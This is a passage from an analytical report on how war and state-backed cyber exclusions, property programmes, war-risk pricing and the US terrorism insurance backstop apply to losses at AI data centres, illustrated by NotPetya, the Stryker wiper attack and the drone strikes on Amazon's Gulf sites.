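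The insurers cited an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or its agents. Their consultant, Kroll, had concluded that people working for Russia were very likely behind the attack. The insurers argued that "hostile" covers anything a government does out of ill will.

Merck won in the trial court in December 2021 and on appeal in May 2023. The appeal judges held that the exclusion requires military action, and that an attack on a company that supplies accounting software to civilian customers doesn't qualify. They therefore didn't have to decide whether Russia was responsible. Earlier courts had applied war exclusions to the death of a passenger when a German submarine sank the Lusitania, and to a fire that a military flare started near Saigon, but no court had applied one to anything like NotPetya. The trial judge added that the insurers knew about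 cyberattacks and had not changed the exclusion's wording.

The appeal judges declined to say which cyberattacks might count as warlike. Kennedys, a law firm that often acts for insurers, argues in *What is Hostile or Warlike?* that the decision is wrong because the exclusion never mentioned "traditional" warfare. Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* (2026) suggests that an English court might well decide differently.

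Reports of how much the insurers paid are unreliable. Forrester's *When Cyber Insurance Meets Cyber War, Coverage Becomes Conditional* gives settlements of $1.4 billion for Merck and $100 million for Mondelez, a food company that sued the insurer Zurich over its own NotPetya losses. These figures match the amounts the companies claimed, and the terms of both settlements are confidential. Merck's policies also had a $150 million deductible, so on a $1.4 billion loss the insurers would have owed at most about $1.25 billion. Many of Merck's insurers settled before the appeal, leaving eight to dispute just under $700 million of cover. Those eight settled in January 2024, before New Jersey's Supreme Court could rule. Mondelez had settled in 2022, also without a judgment.

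### What Lloyd's requires

Lloyd's is a market where groups of investors, called syndicates, sell insurance. In August 2022 Lloyd's told the syndicates to change the wording of their standalone cyber policies from March 2023. According to Simmons & Simmons, each policy must exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's security or its ability to function. The policy must also make clear whether it covers computers outside that country, and set out a robust way to decide which state was responsible.

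In Lloyd's' *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024), the market sorted the resulting clauses into seven types. Types 6 and 7 were temporary exceptions and non-compliant wordings, which Lloyd's decided to phase out. The other five treat state attacks as follows:

| Type | Attack that is part of a war | Peacetime attack that seriously impairs a state | Other peacetime attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
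| 1 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| 2 | Excluded | Excluded | Not excluded |
| 3 | Excluded | Excluded, except for computers outside the impaired state | Not excluded |
| 4 | Excluded only inside the warring states | As type 3 | Not excluded |
| 5 | Excluded | Replaced by two tests: whether a state responded with force, and whether infrastructure failed widely | Not excluded |

Lloyd's has barred type 4 since January 2025. A syndicate that wants to cover hacking in a conventional war now has to sell that cover separately.

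According to DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024), these rules apply only to Lloyd's syndicates, some of which thought the rules made them uncompetitive. Elsewhere, many insurers still use wording close to a clause from 1938. A large company usually buys its cover in layers from several insurers, an arrangement called a tower. Araullo (2026) reports in *Stryker cyberattack tests insurers' war exclusion boundaries* that some clients of the broker Marsh have five or more different war exclusions in one tower, so one insurer could pay for an attack while another refuses.

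### The tests in order

The Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body for the firms that run syndicates, publishes model clauses. The most widely adopted, exclusion No. 4, has several versions. The original, *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, dates from November 2021. The revised version, a type 3 clause called *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, dates from January 2023.

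The first test is whether a state was behind the attack. Under the 2023 version, the attacker must have acted for the state, at its direction or under its control. A group that supports a government but picks its own targets may not meet this test. The 2021 definition of an attack covered disrupting, manipulating or destroying information, and in 2023 the association added copying and removing it. Munich Re's *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) kept the narrower list, so under that clause an intruder who only copies files may not have carried out a "cyber operation".

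The 2023 version defines war as armed conflict involving physical force, whether or not anyone declares it. Drone strikes such as those on Amazon's Gulf data centres fall directly under this part of the exclusion. Hacking is excluded if it is part of a war or of "the immediate preparation for a war". A loss that first looked insured might turn out to be excluded if, for example, a state hacked a data centre to shut it down and invaded its neighbour a few days later.

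Even without a war, the insurer can refuse to pay if the attack had a "major detrimental impact" on a state's security or defence, or on its functioning by disrupting an essential service. Essential services include, but are not limited to, finance, health and utilities. Simmons & Simmons call "major detrimental impact" a high threshold, and note that nobody has tested how long the impairment must last. Allens' *Insurance in a time of cyber war* (2022) warned that undefined terms in the original clauses would cause disputes.

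The insurer has to prove that the exclusion applies. Under the 2023 version, both sides consider whatever "objectively reasonable evidence" is available, which may include an official statement by the government of the country where the computers are. The 2021 version made that government's view the main factor and let the insurer withhold payment while waiting for it, but the Lloyd's Market Association dropped both rules in 2023. The association also published a variant with no paragraph on attribution. Insurers who use it have to explain to Lloyd's how they will decide who was behind an attack, according to the association's *Cyber War Clauses* (2025).

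### Three attacks on an AI data centre

Coverage depends heavily on the exclusion's wording. The war exclusion in Chubb's *Cyber ERM* (2022), a complete policy, depends mainly on how governments react. It applies if, for example, a G7 leader cites a state's hacking as a reason to use force, or the UN Security Council responds with sanctions. The table below covers only war exclusions and assumes that the insurer can prove a state was responsible.

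| Invented attack | Type 1 clause | 2023 exclusion No. 4 | Chubb's 2022 wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silent theft of weights | Excluded | Probably not excluded | Probably not excluded |
| Cooling shutdown in peacetime | Excluded | Probably not excluded | Probably not excluded |
| Cloud-wide wiper attack during a war | Excluded | Excluded | Unclear |

If hackers working for a state copied the weights of a developer's best model over several months without disrupting its systems, the insurer's best argument under exclusion No. 4 would be that the theft damaged national security. AI companies often say that stolen weights would do this, so the insurer could cite the developer's own statements. But the clause requires a major impact, which is hard to show if nobody has yet used the stolen model.

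The developer would still recover very little. A cyber policy may pay for investigators, lawyers and claims over customers' data, but usually not for the value of what the thief took. In the policy wording of the insurer Hiscox (2022), data recovery costs do not include the economic value of the data, "including the value of any trade secrets". Beazley excludes the value of lost data that the client does not restore. After a theft of weights there is nothing to restore, because the owner still has the original. In Chubb's policy, "theft" means taking money or securities. The developer would recover just as little if the thief were a criminal or an employee.

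Chubb's policy also has a trade-secret exclusion, but this concerns secrets that the policyholder takes from others. A cloud company might have better cover than the developer, because Chubb's definition of a security failure includes failing to protect confidential corporate information that a third party has provided. If someone stole a developer's weights from a cloud company with this policy, the developer could sue the cloud company, whose insurer might pay. However, the contract between the developer and the cloud company may limit the damages, and the policy limit could be tiny compared with the value of the model.

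If hackers working for a state stopped the coolant pumps at an AI training site in peacetime and left it idle for two weeks, the war clause would probably not be the main obstacle to a claim unless it was type 1. A training site is probably not an essential service, although a site that runs models for hospitals or the armed forces might be. Some more generous wordings on the Lloyd's Market Association's list do not exclude an attack that affects only the insured company.

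Other exclusions matter more here. Chubb's policy excludes property damage, so it wouldn't pay for burnt-out chips or a ruined transformer. A claim for lost income would be stronger if the chips shut down without damage. But the policy also excludes fire, flood and "any other physical event, however caused", and an insurer might argue that overheating counts as a physical event.

Ownership could also affect coverage. Many policies exclude infrastructure failures, though the association notes that Marsh's version of this exclusion doesn't apply to infrastructure the client controls. At a site like Abilene, different companies run the building and the computers. A cloud provider's or developer's policy might therefore not cover a failure of the landlord's cooling plant, depending on whether the policy's definition of infrastructure includes cooling equipment.

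A state at war with the United States could release a wiper, malware that destroys data, and erase servers across a large cloud provider. The insurer could then refuse claims under Exclusion No. 4 both because the attack was part of a war and because it probably disrupted the banks and hospitals that use the cloud. The exception for computers abroad doesn't cover attacks that are part of a war, so a Swedish company whose data was in a neutral country could lose its cover too.

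Policyholders could argue that the hackers supported the government but acted on their own, or that the attack happened during the war without being part of it. The exclusion is less certain to apply under Chubb's wording, because if the war had started with missile strikes, perhaps nobody would cite the later wiper attack as a reason to use force.

Global Finance points out that insurers may be least obliged to pay for the most dangerous accumulation event. If a state released the worm in the Treasury's $49 billion loss estimate during a war, the victims would therefore bear much of that loss themselves.

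### The attack on Stryker

A real attack on 11 March 2026 came close to the third case. A wiper crippled the American medical device company Stryker less than two weeks after the United States and Israel began their strikes on Iran. Handala, a pro-Iranian group, said it had wiped more than 200,000 systems and taken 50 terabytes of data. The claimed 50 terabytes is 25 times the size of the 2-terabyte model in the earlier examples. According to Araullo, the group made no ransom demand.

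The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Fight Comes to Our Shores* (2026) called the Stryker attack the first cyberattack on American soil in the war, which would help an insurer argue that the attack was part of a war. It is harder to establish whether Iran directed it. Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026) reported that, on the day of the attack, neither Stryker nor any cybersecurity agency had confirmed that an Iranian group was responsible. *Iran-linked cyberattack sparks policy debate* reports that Moody's nevertheless described it as the first confirmed Iranian attack of the war. Araullo wrote on 23 March that the US government had still made no formal determination.

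The impairment test would probably not help the insurers. Stryker supplies hospitals, but an interruption at one supplier falls well short of a major impact on the functioning of the United States.

The attack stopped ordering, shipping and manufacturing for weeks, according to MedTech Dive, and Stryker did not give a total for the lost sales. Stryker (2026) reported in October that by the third quarter its sales were growing at 7.7% a year. There is no public account of what cover Stryker had, whether it made a claim or whether an insurer refused to pay, so the case hasn't settled how the new clauses work. In March, Simmons & Simmons described the new clauses as largely untested.

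### Whether insurers should cover state attacks

Insurers say they can't diversify a war. An industry representative quoted in Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Cyber War Exclusions* (2023) said the aim was to exclude catastrophes "that insurance cannot possibly sustainably cover". In the earlier example of a $1 billion layer, an insurer that got no benefit from diversification would have to charge about four times as much.

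This argument supports excluding wars and attacks that damage a whole country, but not every state attack. A state that shuts down one data centre in peacetime causes one large claim, which an insurer can diversify much as it would a factory fire. Type 1 clauses still exclude that loss. Conversely, a faulty software update can hit thousands of clients without any state involvement. Lloyd's acknowledges that not all state-backed attacks are systemic and that systemic risk has other causes. Insurers could instead limit their exposure by the number of clients affected, as Chubb partly does by setting separate terms for widespread events.

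Policyholders object most strongly to attribution, which they say is slow, political and easy to dispute. The United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya only in 2018, and Russia denied it. A government may name a culprit to justify sanctions, or stay silent to protect its sources or a trade negotiation. Covington, the law firm that represented Merck, says disputes over cyber policies often depend on whether the attacker was a private group, a state or both. Forrester argues that cover now depends more on who attacked and in what circumstances than on how well the victim had protected itself.

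The burden of proof partly answers this objection, because the insurer has to pay if nobody can establish who was responsible. But the insurer can delay payment. Merck won its appeal almost six years after the attack. For a company whose capital costs 8% a year, a dollar that arrives six years late is worth about 63 cents, unless a court adds interest.

The burden of proof also gives companies a reason to keep quiet, because the victim usually has the best evidence of who attacked it. A company that publicly blamed a state for an attack on its own data centre, as Anthropic blamed one for the 2025 hacking campaign, would help other potential victims but also give its insurer a reason not to pay.

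The clauses may change again. In June 2026 the Lloyd's Market Association was leading attempts to tighten the definition of war in response to "grey zone" warfare, meaning hostile acts short of open conflict (Adler, 2026, *LMA mulls renaming 'cancelling' war risk cover, tightening definition of war*). A peacetime attack on a data centre's cooling would fall into this category.

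## Insuring the AI data centre itself

A cyber policy is usually one of the smaller policies on an AI data centre. During construction, the owner insures the building work, the equipment on its way to the site and the income it would lose if the site opened late. Once the site is running, the owner needs cover for property damage, income lost during repairs, and claims by customers and neighbours. Computer Weekly's *AON ups insurance offering to protect datacentre developers* reports that a project used to need several policies, but brokers now sell many of these covers as a package.

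### How owners insure a campus

The broker Aon expanded one of the largest packages in July 2026. Data Centre & Network News' *Aon expands data centre insurance programme to $5bn* gives these limits:

| Cover | Highest limit |
| --- | --- |
| Construction, late opening, property damage and lost income | $5 billion |
| Terrorism | $1 billion |
| Equipment in transit | $500 million |
| Cyberattacks and technology errors | $400 million |
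| Claims by third parties | $200 million ($100 million in the US) |

In January the same package offered $2.5 billion for property and $400 million for cyber, according to Insurance Journal's *Aon Expands Data Center Lifecycle Insurance Program to $2.5B* (2026). The property limit therefore doubled in six months while the cyber limit stayed the same. At Abilene, $400 million would pay for about 23 days of idle hardware.

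Insurers divide the cover for a site into a tower of layers, as they do for other large companies. Swiss Re Institute's *Time to build* (2026) explains that each layer has a lead insurer, which usually proposes the wording and price, and often the safety standards, while other insurers take shares. Dozens of insurers and reinsurers may cover one site, according to The Business Times' *US$7 trillion data-centre boom is creating gaps in insurance cover in Apac*. They have to share because some of the largest insurers will risk only a few billion dollars on a single site, as S&P Global Ratings' *Data Centers Offer A Hyperscale Pool Of Insurable Risks* reports.

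Sharing a risk limits each insurer's loss only if the insurer knows what it has insured. Owners sometimes buy separate programmes for the building, the machines and the power plant. If an insurer takes 5% of a $5 billion programme for a building and 5% of another $5 billion programme for the chips inside, its staff may record two separate risks of $250 million, but one fire could cost it $500 million. This mistake is more likely at a site like Abilene, where the building and the chips have different owners.

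Swiss Re's *Insuring AI* (2026) cites an Aon forecast that annual data centre insurance premiums will rise from $10.6 billion to $24.2 billion by 2030. Forecasts of cumulative premiums differ widely. Swiss Re Institute expects about $91 billion from 2026 to 2030, while the broker Howden, using what Swiss Re Institute calls a more conservative method, expects only $26 billion from 2024 to 2030.

Most of these premiums don't pay for cover against hackers. Swiss Re Institute leaves cyber insurance out of its total because that insurance mainly covers tenants rather than the data centres. Past claims come mostly from ordinary accidents. In a 15-year study by the property insurer FM, fire caused 42% of data centre loss costs and liquids nearly 24%.

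Insurers can influence how companies build. In 2026 FM raised the fire resistance it recommends for data centre walls from one hour to two. Insurers could ask for hard-wired trips on cooling systems in the same way, but they would have far fewer past claims to justify the request.

### Why lenders want more cover than exists

An AI data centre can cost more than $20 billion to build, and Swiss Re says installing the chips can double that figure. According to Hindustan Times' *Data centres are straining the insurance market*, the largest insurance programmes typically cover up to $8.5 billion of projects worth up to $25 billion, or about a third of the value.

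Insurers set these limits by estimating the probable maximum loss, the largest loss that engineers think one event could plausibly cause. Abilene's eight buildings cost about $3.9 billion each, including chips. If fire walls and the distance between buildings confined a fire to one building, an $8.5 billion programme would cover more than twice its cost.

Swiss Re reports that lenders nevertheless want insurance limits equal to the full cost of construction. If a company borrowed $20 billion to build a $25 billion site that was then completely destroyed, an $8.5 billion insurance payment would leave the lenders still owed $11.5 billion. Lenders earn only interest if the project succeeds, so they have good reason to worry about a total loss.

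Closing that gap would be expensive. In the earlier pricing example, a well-diversified insurer charged $17 million a year for $1 billion of cover against a loss expected once in 1,000 years. At that price, another $11.5 billion of cover would cost about $196 million a year, while the expected loss would be $11.5 million a year. Most of the premium would pay for the insurer's capital.

Lenders therefore often accept a guarantee instead, which shifts the loss to the guarantor. Swiss Re Institute says that recent data centre financings have relied on guarantees from the companies behind them, including Meta, Google and Nvidia.

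Estimates of probable maximum loss can also be too low. Swiss Re warns that a tornado could damage several buildings on a campus, while estimates for man-made accidents typically assume damage to one building or part of it. A cyberattack could also damage several buildings. If all eight buildings used the same cooling controllers on a connected network, physical fire walls would not confine the damage to one of them.

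### Why the largest technology companies keep the risk

A hyperscaler can often afford to lose a data centre. Amazon held about $143 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of March 2026, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026), and it spent $44 billion on property and equipment in the first three months of the year. Replacing a $25 billion site would take about seven weeks of spending at that rate. The filing also lists self-insurance, meaning losses the company has chosen to pay for itself, among the liabilities Amazon has to estimate.

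For such a company, insurance against rare disasters is poor value. Hindustan Times' *The next big opportunity in data centers* reports that technology firms can balk at the price of full cover and carry much of the risk themselves. In the same article, the chief financial officer of Lloyd's calls the amount of self-insurance an "amazing opportunity" for the industry, but that doesn't mean these companies need more cover.

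Some companies insure the risk through a captive, an insurance company that they own. A captive can collect premiums from the parent's divisions and build up a record of losses. Unless it buys reinsurance, it has no outside money to draw on, so a large loss still falls on the parent.

S&P Global Ratings expects hyperscalers to keep covering much of their exposure through their own captive insurers, especially for lost income, which is hard to estimate when computing work can move between sites. A smaller GPU cloud provider or a landlord with one large loan has fewer options. If it can't buy enough cover, it may have to find a richer guarantor or pay more for its loan.

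Self-insurance has mixed effects on security. A company that pays for its own losses saves the full amount of any loss it prevents, but it may have no outside insurer to inspect its defences.

### A hacked cooling system

Property insurance usually pays for lost income only if physical damage caused the loss. Many property policies also have broad cyber exclusions, while cyber policies may not adequately cover physical damage, as Law360 (2026) warns. An attack on the cooling system could therefore cause losses that neither policy fully covers. The table shows how common policy wordings would probably apply, setting aside the war clauses.

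| Result of the attack | Property policy with a cyber exclusion | Cyber policy without physical damage | Cyber policy with physical damage added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The chips switch off undamaged | Nothing | Lost income after a waiting period | Lost income after a waiting period |
| Pumps and chips burn out | Nothing | Investigation costs, perhaps some lost income | Repairs and lost income, up to the limit |
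| Hackers shut down the local power company | Nothing | Often nothing, because of an infrastructure exclusion | Depends on the wording |

An owner with both ordinary policies could still have to pay for new pumps and chips itself. Aon's package shows that insurers will fill this gap, since its cyber section covers physical damage, as well as delays and lost income when nothing is damaged. But the $400 million limit is about a tenth of the cost of one building at Abilene.

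The owner may also have to argue with two groups of insurers. The property insurers would want to show that a hacker caused the damage, and the cyber insurers would want to show that the loss was physical. The cause may be unclear for months if the attackers falsified the temperature readings.

Even when an insurer accepts a claim, it may not pay for the whole loss. Cover for lost income traditionally lasts until the owner has repaired the site, but customers who moved their work elsewhere may not have returned by then. Operators' contracts also often promise customers credits if service falls below a minimum level. Swiss Re Institute says insurers often exclude those credits, though Aon's package covers some of them.

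A developer that rents its computers does not own the property that would be damaged, so it needs contingent business interruption cover, which pays when a supplier's failure stops the policyholder's work. Swiss Re Institute says insurers currently offer little of it, because one failure at a shared site could bring claims from many tenants at once.

### Waiting periods and cover for downtime

Hindustan Times reports that some policies have a waiting period of 12 or 24 hours. At Abilene, the owners would waste about $8.5 million of hardware time during a 12-hour wait. A policy with a 12-hour waiting period would have covered at most two and a half hours of Amazon's October 2025 outage, and one with a 24-hour period would have covered none of it.

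An attacker could cause large uninsured losses through repeated short shutdowns, even without intending to exploit the waiting period. Ten separate ten-hour shutdowns at Abilene would waste about $71 million of hardware time, but none would outlast a 12-hour waiting period. The owner could recover something only if the policy treated the shutdowns as one event.

Outages without damage are hard to insure. Hamish Ravindran of Howden told reporters in October 2026, "Outage is a huge uninsured gap right now," and said that in 18 months of searching, only three insurers had come close to a solution. Howden makes money by selling insurance, but S&P Global Ratings and Swiss Re Institute also describe such cover as limited.

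One alternative is parametric cover, which works like the parametric bonds described earlier but pays the operator according to measured downtime. Suppose a policy pays $500,000 for every hour after the sixth, up to $20 million. For an outage of 14 and a half hours, the operator would receive $4.25 million, whether or not anything broke, and wouldn't have to prove how much income it had lost.

The payment could still be far too small, and in this example would cover less than half of the $10 million or so of wasted hardware time at Abilene. Insurers must also consider who controls the meter. Howden points out that an outage can start when someone accidentally turns off the power. An operator with a generous policy would have less reason to prevent that or to restart quickly. An independent meter and a payment below the likely loss would reduce these problems.

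According to The Business Times, insurers are developing this cover mainly for companies that rent space to many customers and promise them constant service. It would suit an AI data centre that answers customers' requests. A training site may need a different measure, because its machines can keep running while an attacker corrupts the model.

### The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

The clearest test of this market was a drone attack rather than a cyber attack. On 1 March 2026 Iran struck Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, in retaliation for the American and Israeli campaign against it. According to Insurance Journal, drones directly hit two sites in the UAE, and another landed close enough to a site in Bahrain to damage it. The lawyer Mahmoud Abuwasel calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider in *The Legal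 and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (2026).

Amazon divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres with separate power and networks, so that customers can keep running if one fails. The strikes impaired two of the UAE region's three zones at once. The third kept working, though some of its services depended on the other two. Abuwasel lists three large UAE banks, the ride-hailing company Careem and the data company Snowflake among those that reported outages.

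AWS's Bahrain region lost one zone in March and a second in April, which took the whole region offline, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). At the end of April, Amazon said restoring both regions would take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026).

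On 15 September Amazon announced that it had permanently lost any data that customers had stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the UAE zones. Amazon said most customers had already moved, using backups where they had them. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* adds that cruise missiles later struck the Bahrain data centre, which Iranian state media claimed had been destroyed.

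The strikes show that a probable maximum loss can be too low if it treats zones as independent and allows for the loss of only one, because an enemy can choose to hit several. Backups in another country would have saved the data, but Abuwasel notes that local laws require some customers to keep their data in the country.

The drones did more lasting damage than Amazon's software failure in October 2025 but affected fewer people. Fortune (2026) reported that the disruption from the drones seemed localised, while earlier software faults had caused outages around the world. Insurers of cloud customers may therefore have more to fear from a hacker who exploits shared software, while the owner of the buildings may have more to fear from a missile.

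### Who paid for the strikes

The strikes reportedly cost Amazon about $150 million in customer credits, a figure that *Amazon loses $150M after drones hit its data centers* (Caplan-Fisher, 2026) attributes to *Forbes*. The estimate appears to cover only March, when Amazon waived its usage charges in the UAE region. It leaves out the ruined buildings and machines, and any income Amazon lost later while billing was suspended. Amazon could easily afford the credits, which were about 0.6% of its operating income for the quarter.

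The evidence for Caplan-Fisher's headline, that insurance won't cover the losses, is thin. It comes from Tom Harper, a data centre specialist at the insurance broker Gallagher, who told *Forbes* that policies typically exclude war. He was describing the market in general, and Amazon's own policies are not public. Amazon may have had little outside insurance on the sites.

Because Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility, an insurer could easily have applied any war exclusion, without the disputes over attribution that follow cyberattacks.

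Customers may have a better claim against their cloud provider than against an insurer. Abuwasel points to a Dubai case about a charter flight that the operator cancelled when Saudi Arabia closed its airspace during the Yemen war. In 2017 the courts ruled against the operator, partly because it had signed the contract during the war and should have expected disruption. Abuwasel thinks regional courts would probably treat strikes on a data centre the same way and make providers refund their customers. The argument seems weaker for contracts signed before anyone had attacked a cloud provider.

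A claim against Iran seems almost certain to fail. In 1898 the US Navy cut a British company's telegraph cables during the war with Spain, and in 1923 an international tribunal ruled that the United States owed the company nothing. The company had carried official Spanish messages, much as Amazon's cloud handles work for the US military.

### The price of war cover in the Gulf

Property owners who want protection against war have to buy it separately, in a specialist market. The best-known figures for its price after the strikes come from one person, Joe Peiser, who runs Aon's risk capital business. The news site Semafor published them on 2 April 2026 in *The cost of 'war insurance' in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026). They are a broker's account, not a survey of contracts, though Aon is large enough to know what insurers were charging.

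Peiser said $100 million of cover against war and terrorism cost $250,000 a year before the war and $5 million by April, a rise in the rate on line from 0.25% to 5%. According to the same interview, data centre developers had been able to buy up to $3 billion of cover for one property, but Peiser thought the most Aon could now arrange was about $100 million.

A rate on line gives an upper guide to how likely the insurer thinks a full payout is, because the premium also has to cover expenses and capital. At a 5% rate, the chance that the price can support depends on those other costs:

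- **No other costs:** the insurer could believe in a chance of up to 5% a year, or 1 in 20.
- **Capital for a fifth of the limit, at 8% a year:** capital takes up 1.6 points of the price, which leaves at most 3.4%, or about 1 in 29.
- **Capital for half the limit:** capital takes up 4 points, which leaves at most 1%, or 1 in 100.

Allowing for small claims and expenses would lower these figures further. The pre-war price of 0.25% implied a chance of at most 1 in 400. It also left almost nothing for capital, since even with no expected claims it would pay for capital equal to only about 3% of the limit. Insurers had apparently seen a Gulf war as a small risk that they could easily diversify.

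A policy can pay out in full even if the data centre is only partly damaged. A policy with a $100 million limit on a $3 billion site pays out in full once the damage reaches a thirtieth of the site's value, which a few drones might cause. The chance of losing the whole site must be lower than the chance of losing $100 million. Buyers competing for scarce cover may also have pushed prices above what insurers thought the risk justified. Days before the article appeared, the Revolutionary Guard had threatened the Middle East facilities of 18 American companies.

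The fall in limits probably mattered more than the rise in price. Before the war, the owner of a $3 billion site could have insured all of it for about $7.5 million a year, assuming the same rate applied to the whole amount. By April, the owner could insure about 3% of the site for $5 million. Full cover at the new rate would have cost $150 million a year, but nobody seemed to be selling it.

Owners who had bought war cover earlier paid the old, lower prices. Peiser estimated that insurers had $50 billion of these policies active in the Middle East. At a rate of 0.25%, those policies would have brought in $125 million a year in premiums. Peiser expected losses to exceed the $750 million that insurers had lost in Ukraine over four years, which equals six years of those premiums.

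Owners can also use the new price to estimate roughly how much to spend on defence. Tom's Hardware reports that the UAE is considering underground data centres. If building a $3 billion site underground cost an extra $500 million and removed the war risk, the protection would be worth up to $150 million a year at a 5% rate and would pay for itself in a little over three years. If the rate fell back to 0.25% after the war, recovering the extra cost would take 67 years, far longer than the chips would last.

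## Government backstops for losses insurers will not carry

Insurers pulled back after the attacks of 11 September 2001, as they did in the Gulf in 2026. The 2001 attacks cost them about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and they began to exclude terrorism from commercial policies. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the federal government shares insurers' losses from large terrorist attacks. Congress wrote the rules with physical attacks in mind, so it is unclear how far they would cover losses from a state hacking a data centre.

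### How the terrorism programme pays

The Federal Insurance Office, which helps the Treasury run the programme, describes these steps:

1. Insurers must offer terrorism cover with most kinds of commercial policy, on much the same terms as their other cover. Customers can refuse it, and the law doesn't set the price.
2. After an attack, the Treasury secretary consults the attorney general and the homeland security secretary and decides whether to certify it as an act of terrorism. The insurance losses must reach at least $5 million.
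3. The government pays nothing unless certified attacks cost insurers as a group more than $200 million in a calendar year. This is the programme's trigger.
4. Each insurer first pays a deductible, equal to 20% of the premiums it earned the year before in the kinds of insurance the programme covers.
5. Above the deductible, the government pays 80% of the insurer's losses and the insurer pays 20%.
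6. Payments stop once insured losses for the year reach $100 billion. Insurers that have met their deductibles owe nothing beyond that point either.
7. The Treasury recovers money through surcharges on commercial insurance policies.

Suppose an insurer earned $2 billion in eligible premiums last year, and a certified attack costs it $1.5 billion and the industry $10 billion. The insurer pays the first $400 million. Of the remaining $1.1 billion, the government pays $880 million and the insurer $220 million, so the insurer pays $620 million in total.

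The Treasury must then collect 140% of its payment, or about $1.23 billion, through a surcharge. Collecting it over one year would add roughly 0.4% to the $327 billion of eligible premiums. Companies pay the surcharge even if they declined terrorism cover.

Surcharges are mandatory if insurers' own payments fall short of a figure the Treasury recalculates each year, $58.7 billion for 2026. For any attack that costs insurers less than this, taxpayers get all their money back. At the $100 billion cap, the most they could lose is about $41 billion, and the Treasury could choose to recover that too. Taxpayers were less protected under the 2014 rules, when they would have borne $23 billion of a $50 billion attack, according to *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act* (Naamane, 2025), a statement to Congress from its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

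The programme still makes cover cheaper, because the government doesn't have to set aside capital. In the earlier example of a $1 billion layer, an insurer with no other risks to balance it charged $85 million a year, of which $80 million paid for capital. If the government took 80% of the layer for free, the insurer could charge $17 million. Only $4 million of the $68 million saving comes from lower expected claims, and the rest comes from the lower cost of capital.

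### The Ashburn exercise

The Treasury has never certified an attack, so the best evidence of how the programme would work is its exercise about data centres in Ashburn, Virginia. Of the $14.6 billion in losses that insurers reported, they would pay about $5.6 billion themselves, private reinsurers $4.1 billion and the government $4.8 billion. The government's share varies with the type of insurer:

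| Type of insurer | Total loss | Government pays | Government's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger US insurers | $4.2 billion | $1.1 billion | 26% |
| Foreign insurers | $5.6 billion | $1.5 billion | 27% |
| Captives | $4.7 billion | $2.2 billion | 48% |

Captives benefit from the government backstop mainly because they collect few premiums and so have small deductibles. This could help hyperscalers, which often insure themselves through captives. If terrorists destroyed a $1 billion building insured by a captive with $20 million in eligible premiums, the captive's deductible would be $4 million and the government would pay $797 million. Some commenters have asked the Treasury whether captives carry enough of the risk.

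The attack scenario in the U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) assumes that a group with no ties to a state claims responsibility, the Treasury certifies the attack quickly, and insurers' exclusions for infrastructure failures don't apply. If a foreign government were behind the attack, insurers and officials could dispute all three assumptions.

### Would a state's cyberattack qualify?

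Naamane lists three reasons why the Treasury might be unable to certify a cyberattack. The law requires an act that is violent or dangerous to human life, property or infrastructure, but many attacks only copy data or interrupt a service. The act must also be part of an effort to coerce the US population or government, but many hackers only want money. The damage must also occur in the United States, with a few exceptions, such as US diplomatic missions. The table applies these tests to two invented attacks by a state.

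| Test | Silent theft of model weights | Shutdown of a US cloud provider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violent or dangerous | Probably fails | Probably passes if it endangers hospitals or utilities |
| Meant to coerce | Probably fails | Depends on what the attackers want |
| Damage in the US | Passes only if copying counts as damage | Passes for US sites, but doubtful for servers abroad |

A state that steals model weights usually wants nobody to notice, so the theft is rarely an attempt at coercion. Even if the Treasury certified the theft, it would have few insured losses to share, because cyber policies rarely cover the value of a stolen model.

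An attack that shuts down a data centre has a better chance of qualifying for the programme. The motive would be clear if the attackers demanded that the United States stop arming an ally. But a state trying to slow an American AI developer might make no demand that the Treasury could cite. The location test can also exclude obviously violent attacks. The programme would not have covered the damage to Amazon's Gulf data centres because they are outside the United States.

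The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act has a narrower war exclusion than private insurers do. The Treasury cannot certify an act that is part of a war declared by Congress, except for workers' compensation coverage. The United States fought in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq without such a declaration, so an attack during a similar conflict could still qualify.

Certifying a state cyber attack as terrorism may do little for the victims, because the government only reimburses losses that insurers have paid. An insurer's terrorism cover can probably carry the same exclusion for state-backed attacks as the rest of the policy. If a state released data-wiping malware during an undeclared war, the Treasury could certify the attack while insurers owed their clients nothing. Certification could even hurt clients, because an official finding that a foreign government was responsible would help insurers prove that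 the exclusion applies.

At least 11% of US cyber cover falls under types of insurance that the programme excludes, such as professional liability. The American Academy of Actuaries, in a comment quoted by the Federal Insurance Office, says that publicly identifying the attackers may take a long time.

### The 2026 renewal

The US terrorism insurance programme expires at the end of 2027. The House voted 373 to 15 on 29 June to extend it to 2034, according to Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism* (2026). The bill, H.R. 7128, would raise the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million in 2029. Once the Treasury began considering an event for certification, it would have 30 days to say so publicly. *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* (Hermann, 2026), an article for actuaries written before the vote, describes a further deadline of 90 days for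 the decision. That deadline would help cyber victims, though investigators may not know by then who attacked them.

Few members of Congress want insurers to carry more of the risk. Hermann reports that a House committee rejected, by 49 votes to 2, an amendment that would have cut the government's share to 70%, raised the trigger to $250 million and ordered a study of charging insurers an annual fee. In the worked example, a 70% government share would have cost the insurer another $110 million.

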